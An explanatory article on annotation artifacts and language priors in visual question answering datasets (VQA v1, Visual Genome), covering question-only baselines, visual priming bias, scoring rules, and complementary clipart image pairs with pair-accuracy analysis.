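# Annotation artifacts in visual question answering and Visual Genome, and complementary image pairs as a remedy

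## The task, the datasets and what it means to answer without looking

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a program receives a picture and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?", and has to return the right answer. Since the mid-2010s researchers have used the task to measure how well programs understand images, training and testing them on large collections of pictures, questions and human answers. In 2025 the competitions built on the best known of these collections won the Mark Everingham Prize for "stimulating a new strand of vision and language research", according to the VQA project's website.

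The people who write the questions and answers for these datasets have habits that a program can learn. If "tennis" is the most common answer to questions about sport, a program that always answers "tennis" to them will often be right without the picture, and its score will overstate how well it uses the pictures. One remedy is to pair each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers, so that the same answer can't be right for both.

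### How VQA v1 came about

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task and built the dataset now known as VQA v1. The dataset's 204,721 photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. They added 50,000 clipart scenes so that researchers could study reasoning without the difficulty of recognising things in real photographs.

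Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Three different workers each wrote one question per picture, for a total of 614,163 questions about the photographs. In pilot studies the researchers had asked for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and they kept the robot because it drew the most varied and interesting questions. The final instructions said that the robot already recognised objects, places, facial expressions and colours, and asked for a question that it probably could not answer but any human could answer easily "while looking at the scene in the image". Workers also saw the earlier questions about the same picture, to discourage repeats.

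The instructions told workers to write questions that require the image. Agrawal and colleagues describe no step for removing questions that could be answered without it, but they did have three workers answer each question without seeing the image. These answers scored 40.81% overall and 67.60% on yes/no questions, while people who saw the image scored 83.30% overall.

Ten workers who had not written the question looked at the picture and gave the official answers, each replying with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Single words make up 89.32% of the answers about photographs, and about 38% of the questions have "yes" or "no" as their answer.

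### The scoring rule

Ten people often disagree, if only over wording. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, counted the questions in the validation part of VQA v1 on which all ten gave the same answer and found 35%. The dataset's scoring rule therefore gives partial credit. If n of the ten annotators gave the answer that the program gives, then

score = min(n / 3, 1)

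so three matching annotators are enough for full marks. One of Jolly and colleagues' examples is a question about how some vegetables have been cut. Four annotators wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". A program that answers "diced" scores 1, "cubed" or "squares" scores 2/3, and "with knife" scores 1/3.

The official software refines this rule by leaving out each of the ten annotators in turn, applying the rule to the remaining nine, and averaging the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) gives the formula. If three annotators gave an answer, it scores 1 in the seven rounds that include all three and 2/3 in the three rounds that leave one of them out, for an average of 0.9. An answer that two annotators gave scores 0.6, an answer that one gave scores 0.3, and an answer that four or more gave scores 1. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the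 averaging is meant to make machine scores comparable with human ones. Before comparing strings, the software also puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into digits. The match must then be exact, so a synonym scores 0 unless an annotator used it.

Partial credit raises the scores of programs that guess. A program that tosses a coin on a yes/no question has an expected score of 50% if all ten annotators agree. If they split eight to two, the majority answer earns 100% and the minority answer 60%, so the coin averages 80%. It averages 95% at seven to three and 100% at six to four, where both answers earn full marks. A program that always answers "yes" also benefits. Agrawal and colleagues found that 58.83% of the yes/no answers about photographs were "yes", yet always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on questions of this type. (The two figures come from different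 parts of the data, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much partial credit adds.) A score of 70% on yes/no questions is therefore no evidence that a program uses the image, and a blind program's result is best compared with those of other guessers scored under the same rule.

VQA v1 also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. The wrong options, known as decoys, include answers from workers who had not seen the picture, the ten most popular answers in the dataset, and answers to other questions picked at random.

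### Visual Genome

Krishna, Zhu and colleagues built *Visual Genome* to describe each picture in much more detail. More than 33,000 Mechanical Turk workers annotated 108,077 photographs that appear both in COCO and in a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The per-image averages and the number of question-answer pairs below come from the paper, and the other totals come from Hugging Face, a site that hosts the data.

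| Component | Average per image | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region descriptions | 50 | 5.4 million |
| Objects | 35 | 3.8 million |
| Attributes | 26 | 2.8 million |
| Relations between objects | 21 | 2.3 million |
| Question-answer pairs | 17 | 1,773,258 |

A scene graph records the objects, attributes and relations in a picture. Krishna and colleagues had noticed that workers who write scene graphs directly keep to easy and frequent relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, so they began with free text. A worker drew three boxes on the picture and described what was in each. The next worker saw the most similar earlier descriptions and had to write something new. This continued until the picture had fifty descriptions. Software rejected any description that was too close to an existing one for that picture, or to one of the hundred most common phrases in the dataset, to keep phrases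 like "sky is blue" from dominating.

Other workers then turned the text into graphs. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", for example, they extracted three objects, the attribute "standing", and the relations "in" (woman, shorts) and "behind" (woman, man). A scene graph made this way contains only what somebody chose to mention, so a missing relation is only weak evidence that the relation is absent from the picture.

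Visual Genome's workers had to begin each question with who, what, where, when, why or how. They also had to avoid ambiguity and speculation, and write questions that are "clearly answerable if and only if the image is shown". Some workers wrote eight question-answer pairs about a whole picture, using at least three of the six question words, while others wrote one pair about a marked region. Krishna and colleagues deliberately left out yes/no questions because a trivial program can do reasonably well on VQA v1 by answering "yes" or "no". Three workers then voted on whether each pair was factually correct. A pair with an easily guessed answer passes this vote because the answer is still correct.

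### Artifacts, priors and shortcuts

The term "annotation artifact" comes from research on text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied a task in which a program reads a sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and they fell into habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" in contradictions. As a result, a simple classifier that never saw the premise labelled 67.0% of one large dataset correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts and listed VQA among the other tasks where models rely on them. An annotation artifact is a regularity that comes from the way a dataset was collected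 and lets a model predict the label without doing the intended task. Because the problem is the uneven spread of a pattern across labels, rather than an error in any single example, Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artifacts across labels rather than deleting them.

A language prior is the probability of each answer given only the question, written P(answer | question). The term covers more than annotation artifacts. "Yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana because most bananas are yellow, whereas "yes" is a good guess for "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" largely because people seldom ask unless they can see one. Better data collection can change the second pattern but not the first. Recent work also uses the term for a property of a model. For vision-language models, which take images and text together as input, *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting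 Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it as reliance on statistical patterns in text.

Researchers usually measure a prior with a question-only model, or blind model, which receives the question and any answer options but no image. Its score is a lower bound on how much of a test can be passed without looking, since a stronger model might score higher. A high score proves that much of the test can be answered without the image, but it does not prove that a model given the image answers without using it. The method is still in use, for example in *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), which uses ChatGPT 5.5 without images as the baseline for a test of metric estimates from single photographs.

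A shortcut is any predictive pattern that yields correct answers without the intended reasoning, and it doesn't have to be in the question. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow is on a beach. In multiple-choice tests, the answer options alone can provide a shortcut. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) trained a model on only the answer options of Visual7W, a dataset drawn from Visual Genome with four options per question, and it chose correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

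### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers normally train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. If they divide the data at random, both parts follow the same distribution, and the test will expose a model that has merely memorised its training examples but not one that relies on a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns these positions, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the shapes swap positions.

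The same holds for questions. Suppose a blind program gives, for each question q, the answer that was commonest in training. With one correct answer per question and the same proportions in both parts, its expected accuracy on the test is

sum over all q of P(q) × max P(a | q)

where the maximum runs over the possible answers a. Every skew in the training answers thus pays off in full at test time. A larger dataset collected in the same way does not help, since the program only estimates the skew more precisely. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, drew the consequence for research: when a new model scores higher on such a split, nobody can tell whether it has become better at connecting words with images or at memorising the priors.

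### Balancing the answers is not enough

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) explains why making all answers equally common, so that the overall distribution of answers P(A) is even, does not fix the problem. In VQA v1, questions that start with "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions that start with "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. The table below keeps these percentages but uses invented counts of each kind of question, chosen so that "yes" and "no" are equally common overall.

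| Question begins | Questions | "Yes" | "No" | Best blind guess | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a clock" | 1,900 | 1,862 | 38 | yes | 1,862 |
| "Is the man standing" | 4,800 | 1,488 | 3,312 | no | 3,312 |
| Both together | 6,700 | 3,350 | 3,350 | | 5,174 (77%) |

Without looking at the picture, a program gets 50% here if it also ignores the question, and 77% if it reads the first few words of the question.

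Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the table, P(A) has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two answers. The average entropy of P(A | Q), the distribution of answers given the opening of the question, is only about 0.68 bits. Goyal and colleagues concluded that a dataset needs high entropy in P(A | Q), so that the answer also depends on the image.

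Balancing the answers within a broad group of questions can still leave individual questions biased. Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common among all questions that begin "Is the man", the answer to "Is the man flying?" could still be "no" every time. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) had already set the stricter goal "that *each particular question is unbiased*", as well as equal totals of "yes" and "no" across the test.

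High uncertainty about the answer is useful only if the image removes it. When annotators disagree about a vague question even while looking at the same image, P(A | Q) also has high entropy, but the question is useless as a test. A dataset should increase the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty, H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I), where H is entropy and I is the image. For a yes/no question, this difference reaches its maximum of one bit when the question is asked about two images and the answer is clearly "yes" for one and clearly "no" for the other.

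## The discovery that models score well without the image, 2014–2016

The researchers who built the first datasets of questions about photographs hoped that the task would be difficult to cheat. In *Hard to Cheat*, Malinowski and Fritz (2015) proposed it as a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They argued that a chatbot can get by on vague remarks if the listener interprets them generously, whereas a question about a picture requires a specific answer. They noticed that common sense narrows the possible answers to some questions, such as which object on the table people use for cutting. But they treated this as a reason to give programs more common sense, not as a weakness of the test.

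Early results looked encouraging. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2015), in *Are You Talking to a Machine?*, trained a system on Chinese questions about COCO photographs and mixed its answers with human ones. Judges took 64.7% of the system's answers for human. The system's answers scored 1.454 out of 2 on average, compared with 1.918 for human answers. On VQA v1, Agrawal and colleagues estimated in 2015 that their best model performed as well as a 4.45-year-old child.

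Neither result shows that the answers came from the pictures. A judge who reads "tennis" beside a photograph of a tennis match can't tell whether the system recognised the court or gave its usual answer to questions about sport. The child's age is mostly a restatement of accuracy. Mechanical Turk workers had estimated how old a person must be to answer each question, and Agrawal and colleagues weighted these ages by the model's accuracy. In a later version of the paper, the average age was 8.98 years, and a better model scored 4.74, about half the average, because it answered about half the questions correctly. The same calculation would give a network that never receives an image an age of a little over four.

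### Question-only networks on VQA v1

The paper that introduced VQA v1 already contained evidence against the optimistic reading. Agrawal and colleagues had trained networks on the questions alone, as a baseline for networks that also received the image. The table gives scores in percent from the 2015 paper and its later version. The human and machine scores come from slightly different parts of the test data.

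| Who or what answers | Input | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yes" | none | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most popular answer for the question type | first words of the question | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| People | question | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Network of 2015 | question | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| Network of 2015 | question and image | 53.74 | 78.94 | 35.24 | 36.42 |
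| Deeper network, later version | question | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Deeper network, later version | question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People | question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

Without images, the 2015 network reached 91% of its score with images, and the deeper network reached 87%. The image made little difference on yes/no and counting questions, which together make up half of the dataset.

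For a simpler network that received the question as an unordered set of words, the benefit of adding the image depended on the question type. The image raised the network's score from 37.96% to 81.12% on "what sport" questions and from 23.12% to 59.70% on "what animal" questions. On "how many" questions the score fell from 43.78% to 40.33%, and on "is there" questions it stayed at about 86%. Agrawal and colleagues explained that their image features described the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognise a sport but not to count objects.

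The question-only networks also beat people who had only the question, by eight to ten points. Common sense can't fully explain this, since people surely have more of it than a 2015 network. Unlike the people, the networks had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of what VQA's annotators ask and how they word their answers. Some of the gap may come from wording, because the scoring rule requires an exact match and a network learns the usual phrasing. People may also vary their guesses, while the best strategy is always to give the most likely answer. The gap is therefore only a rough sign of how much the networks had learned about this dataset.

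*Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2016) reported a result similar to that on VQA v1 for DAQUAR, a 2014 dataset with about 12,500 question-answer pairs on 1,449 indoor scenes. A version of its network without images did better than people who answered without images.

Researchers did not immediately see these scores as a problem. In the 2015 conference paper, Agrawal and colleagues commented only that a score of about 48% showed that the type of question is informative about the answer. They put more weight on the results for people, who without the image scored only about 21% on questions that were not yes/no, and concluded that visual information is critical to the task. This was a fair conclusion about people, but it didn't apply to trained networks. In the later version, they describe the question-only scores as surprisingly good and suggest that the networks exploit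 "subtle statistical priors about the question types". Zhang and colleagues wrote more bluntly that a network could answer almost half of the questions in the dataset without the image, and that such effects can give a false impression of progress towards understanding images.

### Which answers a program can guess

Some of the regularities are large enough to state as rules of thumb:

- "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", according to Goyal and colleagues.
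- "2" is correct for 39% of the questions that begin "How many".
- "White" is correct for 23% of the questions that begin "What color are the", according to Zhang and colleagues.
- "Yes" scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a", whatever the rest of the question asks about.

The last figure includes partial credit for questions on which the annotators disagreed.

The networks learned more than rules based on a question's opening words. Giving the most popular answer for each question type scores 37.54%, as the table shows, whereas the 2015 question-only network scored 48.76%. The extra 11 points must come from the rest of the question. For example, "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the sky?" begin with the same words, but their most likely answers differ.

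### Where the regularities come from

The workers who wrote VQA's questions were looking at the picture, which influenced what they asked. Researchers call this visual priming bias. Their usual example is the question "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", which workers tended to ask only when the picture showed one.

It works by selection. The pictures that people ask a question about are not a random sample of all pictures, and the distortion follows from Bayes' rule:

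odds of "yes" among the questions asked = odds of a clock tower in any picture × (rate of asking when there is one / rate of asking when there is none)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one picture in a hundred shows a clock tower, and that people are a thousand times more likely to ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one. Then 1,000 of every 1,099 such questions would be about pictures with a tower, and guessing "yes" would be correct 91% of the time, even though clock towers are rare in the pictures.

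The same mechanism can favour "no". In the clipart part of VQA v1, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions that begin "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many more of the scenes contain trees full of leaves, but people didn't ask about those. People expect trees to have leaves, so they mention leaves mainly when they are missing. Twenty-two questions are few, but they show that visual priming can lead people to ask about a striking absence as well as a striking presence.

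The effect also extends beyond yes/no questions. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, give the example "What covers the ground?", which workers asked only about pictures with snow on the ground, so a model can guess "snow" without the image.

The choice of pictures is a separate cause. A collection with many photographs of tennis will make "tennis" a common answer however people write their questions. In the clipart scenes, "no" is always the right answer to "is it raining?" because the clipart library has no rain, and to "is the door open?" because it has no open doors.

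Other regularities, such as bananas being yellow, also hold outside the dataset. Goyal and colleagues later found that workers often could not pick out a photograph of a banana in any other colour. Malinowski and colleagues had this kind of pattern in mind when they suggested that a network's use of language biases "can be interpret as learning common sense knowledge". That description fits bananas but not clock towers, because there the network has learned when annotators ask about them. A blind person who asks whether there is a clock tower nearby has not seen the scene, so their question is little evidence that there is one, and a program that leans towards "yes" will mislead them.

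Knowing a true fact about the world isn't enough to tell what a given picture shows. One of VQA's example questions asks for the colour of a fire hydrant. Without the picture, two people guessed red and one guessed yellow, but the hydrant was white and orange.

### What happened when question writers could not see the image

If visual priming causes the excess of "yes" answers, hiding the picture from the question writers should reduce it. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) collected questions this way for *Visual Dialog*, pairing Mechanical Turk workers in a live chat about a COCO photograph. One worker saw only a one-line caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better, while the other saw the photograph and answered. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA by their count.

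The photographs and workers came from the same sources as VQA's, so the drop supports the explanation. But the workers also had a different goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. VQA's workers tried to stump a smart robot and often asked about background details, whereas the chat partners asked general questions such as "Are there people?" and "Is it sunny?".

Hiding the image from the people asking the questions also failed to make it necessary for answering them. In Das and colleagues' test, a model ranks 100 candidate answers, and one measure is how often it puts the human answer first. A simple model did so 41.24% of the time from the question alone and 43.33% of the time with the image. That model learned by scoring candidates, so it could have picked up regularities in how the candidate lists were made, but a model that never scores candidates during training showed a similarly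 small difference (39.78% and 42.04%). Although "yes" and "no" are evenly balanced overall, many individual answers are evidently still easy to guess. Hiding the image also has a practical drawback, because people who can't see a picture sometimes ask about things it doesn't show, and the dataset contains answers such as "I can't tell".

Dataset builders have continued to use the method. For *Context-VQA* (2023), some question writers saw only a description of the image, partly to avoid visual priming.

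### How models respond to cut questions and different images

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh examined three models trained on VQA v1 to find out what models do when they have the image, which question-only networks cannot show. The first model condenses the whole image into a single summary. The second and third use attention, which gives more weight to some regions of the image than to others. The third had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

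| | Whole-image model | Attention model | 2016 winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the validation data | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Questions with the final answer already given after half the words | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of final accuracy reached with half the words | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Questions with one answer for at least half of the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

For the second and third rows, the researchers cut each question off after a certain share of its words and compared the model's answer with its answer to the full question. The whole-image model answered "2" to "How many different directions are the benches facing?" after receiving only "How many", and it kept that answer through the rest of the question. On yes/no questions, the attention model was as accurate after the first few words as after the whole question.

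This test varied only how much of the question the models received; they had the image throughout. Some early answers were reasonable. Given a picture of a man on a lawn and the words "What type of surface", the whole-image model correctly answered "grass", and the rest of the question only specified that the man was standing on it. Still, the test shows that models keep much of their accuracy without the part of the question that usually identifies what it is about.

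The last row is a closer measure of how much the models used the images. For each of the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different images in the validation data, the researchers counted how often a model repeated its most frequent answer. For 56% of these questions, the whole-image model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Both attention models did so less often, which suggests that better models made more use of the image.

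Repeating an answer across images is not a mistake if the answer is right each time, as "snow" is for "What covers the ground?". On questions where a model gave the same answer for 50% to 55% of the images, the three models' accuracies were 56%, 60% and 73%, each above that model's own average, because the dataset's answers were also repetitive.

Two further results suggest that the models relied heavily on the question. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced either the image with an average of all images or the question with an average of all questions, then restored the missing part. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the image, in both of the models they tried. In the second, they measured how far the correct answer to a test question lay from the answers to the most similar training examples. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, with correlations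 of −0.62 for the first two models and −0.47 for the challenge winner. For example, the whole-image model got the colour of green safety cones wrong when the answer to similar training questions was "orange".

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh pointed out that training rewards a model for reproducing the statistics of its data, and that this behaviour is therefore in a sense "correct" for the dataset. They left open whether the remedy was a new kind of model or a dataset with different biases.

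### What follows from a high question-only score

A blind network, which never sees the image, can score 50% on VQA v1, so other scores on the dataset are better judged against that baseline. A model that scores 58% gets over half of the questions right, but it is only about eight points above a blind network.

The difference in accuracy between the full model and the blind network is a net gain, which doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. An 8-point difference therefore doesn't mean that the full model uses the image for only 8% of the questions. Suppose the blind network answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the full model answers 58 correctly, with each answer scored as right or wrong. The questions that both answer correctly could number anywhere from 8 to 50.

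A blind network and a model that receives the image may give the same correct answer for different reasons. On a photograph of a tennis match, the blind network answers "tennis" because that is the most common sport, while the other model may have recognised the game. The score on "what sport" questions rose from 38% to 81% with the image, so the image must have affected some answers. The score on "how many" questions fell when the network received the image, so the image must have changed some answers there too. A lack of improvement therefore does not show that a model ignored the image.

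The gap between question-only models and models that also saw the image widened as models improved. On the validation data, Goyal and colleagues measured 48.21% accuracy for a question-only network and 60.36% for the 2016 challenge winner. Some of this twelve-point difference may come from better processing of the question, since the question-only network had a simpler design, but the result makes it unlikely that models had stopped using images. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues summarized the research of these years more carefully, writing that models were "heavily driven by superficial correlations" and lacked *sufficient* grounding in the image.

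The test with 263 repeated questions kept the question and changed the image, so it came closer to showing whether an answer depends on the image. But it used whatever images the dataset contained, and for a question like "What covers the ground?" the correct answer was the same for every image.

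## The first complementary pairs, made from clipart, 2015–2016

A stricter test needs images that change the correct answer to a question. Zhang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers make such images by editing the clipart scenes of VQA v1. Each worker received a scene and a yes/no question about it, and changed the scene just enough to reverse the answer. For example, a worker could change the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" from "yes" to "no" by moving the sun into open sky.

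Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015) had earlier proposed making answers unpredictable by choosing the questions. Their paper, *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, describes a program that generates questions about a picture so that "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, given the previous questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this idea, but they kept existing human-written questions and changed the pictures.

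### How workers changed the scenes

The clipart library held 20 human figures with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, 31 animals and 99 other objects. Zhang and colleagues used clipart because they considered this kind of editing "nearly impossible in real images". Image-editing software can now do it. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) use one AI model to plan an edit that reverses the answer, an image editor to make the edit and another model to check the result. Zhang and colleagues chose yes/no questions partly because a question like "Is the man playing tennis?" names everything that needs checking, unlike "What is the man playing?"

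Workers had to try the smallest changes first, starting with facial expressions, poses and the direction a figure faced, then moving objects, and adding or removing objects only if nothing else worked. The new scene had to look realistic and the question still had to make sense. For "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker had to make the woman stand up or seat her somewhere else, and could not just delete her. Without this rule, a model might have learned to say "no" whenever something named in the question was missing.

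Teney, Liu and van den Hengel (2016) write in *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* that the two scenes typically differ in only one or two objects. Such small changes also make the test harder, because a rough impression of the scene is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues compare the method to teaching a child by contrast, with one fish beside two fish.

### The size of the dataset and its failures

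Zhang and colleagues sent about half of the yes/no questions to workers so that the balanced dataset would be about as large as the original.

| | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scenes sent to workers | 11,760 | 6,000 |
| Scenes that workers could not change | 1,465 | 672 |
| New scenes | 10,295 | 5,328 |
| Balanced set (original and new scenes) | 22,055 | 11,328 |

The test scenes come from VQA v1's validation data because the answers to its official test questions are not public. The VQA website therefore offers the 11,328 questions about these scenes as a validation set.

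Workers could not change 672 of the test scenes, which make up 11% of the scenes they tried and 5.93% of the balanced test set. The clipart library was too limited. For example, workers could not add rain to a scene.

Ten people answered the question for each new test scene. For another 14.55% of the test set, their most common answer was not the one the editor had intended, either because people disagreed or because the edit was poor. In total, 20.48% of the balanced test set has no partner with the opposite answer, compared with 92.65% of the original test set. The remaining balanced scenes form about 4,500 pairs.

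The most common answer also changed from "yes" to "no". Always answering "yes" scored 68.67% on the original test, and always answering "no" scored 63.85% on the balanced one. Partial credit raises both scores. The clipart library may explain part of the shift towards "no". Workers could usually remove something to turn "yes" into "no", but they couldn't turn "no" into "yes" by adding something the library lacked, so the scenes left without a partner probably lean towards "no".

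### Pair accuracy and its chance levels

To measure whether a model detects the difference between two scenes, Zhang and colleagues used pair accuracy, the share of complementary pairs for which the model answers correctly on both images. They excluded pairs whose majority answers were not opposite and scored each answer as either right or wrong.

In a test made up of perfect yes/no pairs, a question-only model that always gives the same answer to the same question is right on exactly one of the two scenes in each pair. It therefore gets 50% of the scenes right but never both scenes in a pair, however well it has learned which answers are common. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the model's answer may be wrong for both scenes, so 50% is the most it can score.

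A model that guesses at random does better on pairs. If it says "yes" with probability p, separately for each scene, then

accuracy on scenes = (p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

pair accuracy = p × (1 − p)

Pair accuracy reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p = 1/2. A program that tosses a coin for every scene therefore gets a quarter of the pairs right, although it uses no more information about the scenes than one that always answers "yes".

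| Way of guessing | Scenes right | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer for both scenes | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss for each scene | 50% | 25% |
| Coin toss for one scene, opposite answer for the other | 50% | 50% |

The last way works only if the program knows which scenes belong together. Teney and colleagues point out that the test prevents this by presenting each scene separately.

Because chance can mean 0% or 25%, a low pair accuracy needs careful reading. Let a be the share of pairs with both answers right and b the share with both wrong. In the other pairs, the model repeats itself and is right once. Its accuracy on single scenes is then

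a + (1 − a − b) / 2 = (1 + a − b) / 2

A model that usually gives the same answer for both scenes in a pair, but is right whenever its answers differ, can thus have a pair accuracy far below 25% and still do better than chance on single scenes. It therefore helps to also know how often a model repeats its answer. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent test with the same design, reports this as a "collapse rate". Among the pairs where the model gets at least one image right, this is the share where it gives the same answer for both images.

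### A model that checks a claim against the scene

Zhang and colleagues also built a model that answers these questions by treating each one as a claim to verify. Software first reduces the question to a tuple, an ordered list of an object, a relation and a second object. "Is there a cat in the room?" becomes (cat, in, room). The software then finds the clipart pieces that the two object words most likely refer to, based on which words and pieces tend to occur together in the training data. Finally, neural networks answer "yes" or "no" using the question, the tuple and a description of the two pieces, including their positions, poses and surroundings.

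The description comes from the file that defines the scene, so the model doesn't have to recognise any drawings, and its mistakes are about what the scene means. Most of them seem to arise in the final step. In a manual check, 86.3% of the tuples were correct, and given a correct tuple, the software picked the right pieces 95% of the time. Making both of these steps perfect raised the model's score on the original test only from 79.2% to 81.06%.

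The tuple loses some information. For example, "Is the cat on the ground?" and "Is the cat not on the ground?" produce the same tuple, but fewer than 0.1% of the yes/no training questions contain a negation.

This model appears in the table below as the attention model because it concentrates on the pieces that the question mentions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a question-only model and with a whole-scene model, which receives a general description of the scene regardless of the question.

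### What balancing changed

Each model was trained once on the original data and once on the balanced data. All figures are percentages, and all except those for pairs include partial credit.

| Test | Training data | Question-only | Whole-scene | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | original | 78.90 | 78.49 | 79.20 |
| Original | balanced | 60.80 | 69.19 | 72.80 |
| Balanced | original | 65.98 | 65.89 | 68.08 |
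| Balanced | balanced | 63.33 | 71.03 | 74.65 |
| Pairs | original | 0 | 3.20 | 9.84 |
| Pairs | balanced | 0 | 23.13 | 34.73 |

After training on the original data, the three models score within a point of one another on the original test, and the whole-scene model scores slightly below the model that receives no scene. This test alone would suggest that the scene hardly matters. A model can get much of the score from the opening words of the question. Choosing the most common answer for a question's first four words scores 75.11%, and answering "yes" to every question that begins "is there a fire" is correct 97.21% of the time.

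On the balanced test, the same question-only model's accuracy falls from 78.90% to 65.98%, and its lead over always giving the same answer shrinks from ten points to two. The remaining lead may exist because a fifth of the test set has no paired scene with the opposite answer, so the model can still guess the answers to questions like "Is it raining?"

The pairs show that the other two models had learned little from the original data. By the formula above, the whole-scene model, with a pair accuracy of 3.20%, got at most 51.6% of the paired scenes right, and the attention model, with 9.84%, got at most 54.9%. Both were about as accurate as random guessing on single scenes, but unlike random guessing, they mostly gave the same answer to both scenes in a pair.

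Training on balanced data raised pair accuracy to 23.13% and 34.73%, probably because a model could then reliably reduce its training errors only by using the scene. More data can't explain the gain, because the balanced training set was slightly smaller than the unbalanced one after validation examples were held out of each (about 19,900 compared with 22,000).

The results are still poor. Even the attention model's score of 34.73% means that it got at most 67.4% of the paired scenes right, while random guessing would get half. Ambiguous questions don't explain the low scores, since every pair in this test has majority answers that match what the editor intended. The score of 74.65% on the whole balanced test is much higher mainly because it includes partial credit and scenes without partners.

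### Why balanced training lowers the original score

Balanced training had a cost on the original test. The question-only model lost 18.1 points, the whole-scene model 9.3 and the attention model 6.4.

This is what one should expect when the evidence from the scene is uncertain. The best answer then depends on how common each answer is as well as on what the scene shows:

odds of "yes" = odds of "yes" for this question × strength of the evidence from the scene

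As an invented example, suppose "yes" is the right answer for 90% of the scenes paired with a certain question in the original data, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a model estimates the scene it receives to be three times as likely if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". The combined odds are 3 to 1 for "yes", so a model that has learned the skew answers "yes" and is right three times out of four. A model trained on balanced data starts from even odds and arrives at 3 to 1 for "no", which is the better answer on a balanced test but the worse one on the original data.

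If models could determine the answer from the scene, the frequency of each answer would not matter and balancing would not lower their accuracy. The attention model, which made the best use of the scene, accordingly lost the least. Models may also have lost accuracy because they saw less varied questions in training, since the balanced training set has about half as many of the original questions, each with up to two scenes.

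After balanced training, the attention model leads the question-only model by 12 points on the original test, compared with 0.3 points before. A lower score on that test therefore doesn't mean that a model has become worse at using scenes.

### Later results and objections

Teney and colleagues soon raised pair accuracy from 34.73% to 39.1% with a network that represents both the scene and the question as graphs. The scene graph connects objects by their positions, and the question graph connects words by their grammatical relations. They found that training was more stable when the two scenes of a pair were kept together, and suggested that the pairs push a model towards the relevant details.

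Their score on single scenes rose only from 74.65% to 74.94%. Teney and colleagues consider the pair measure more meaningful, but the network may simply have changed its answer more often, in the wrong direction as well as the right one. By the formula, if a rises and the accuracy on single scenes stays the same, b must have risen too. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether this happened, because the single-scene score also covers questions that the pair test leaves out.

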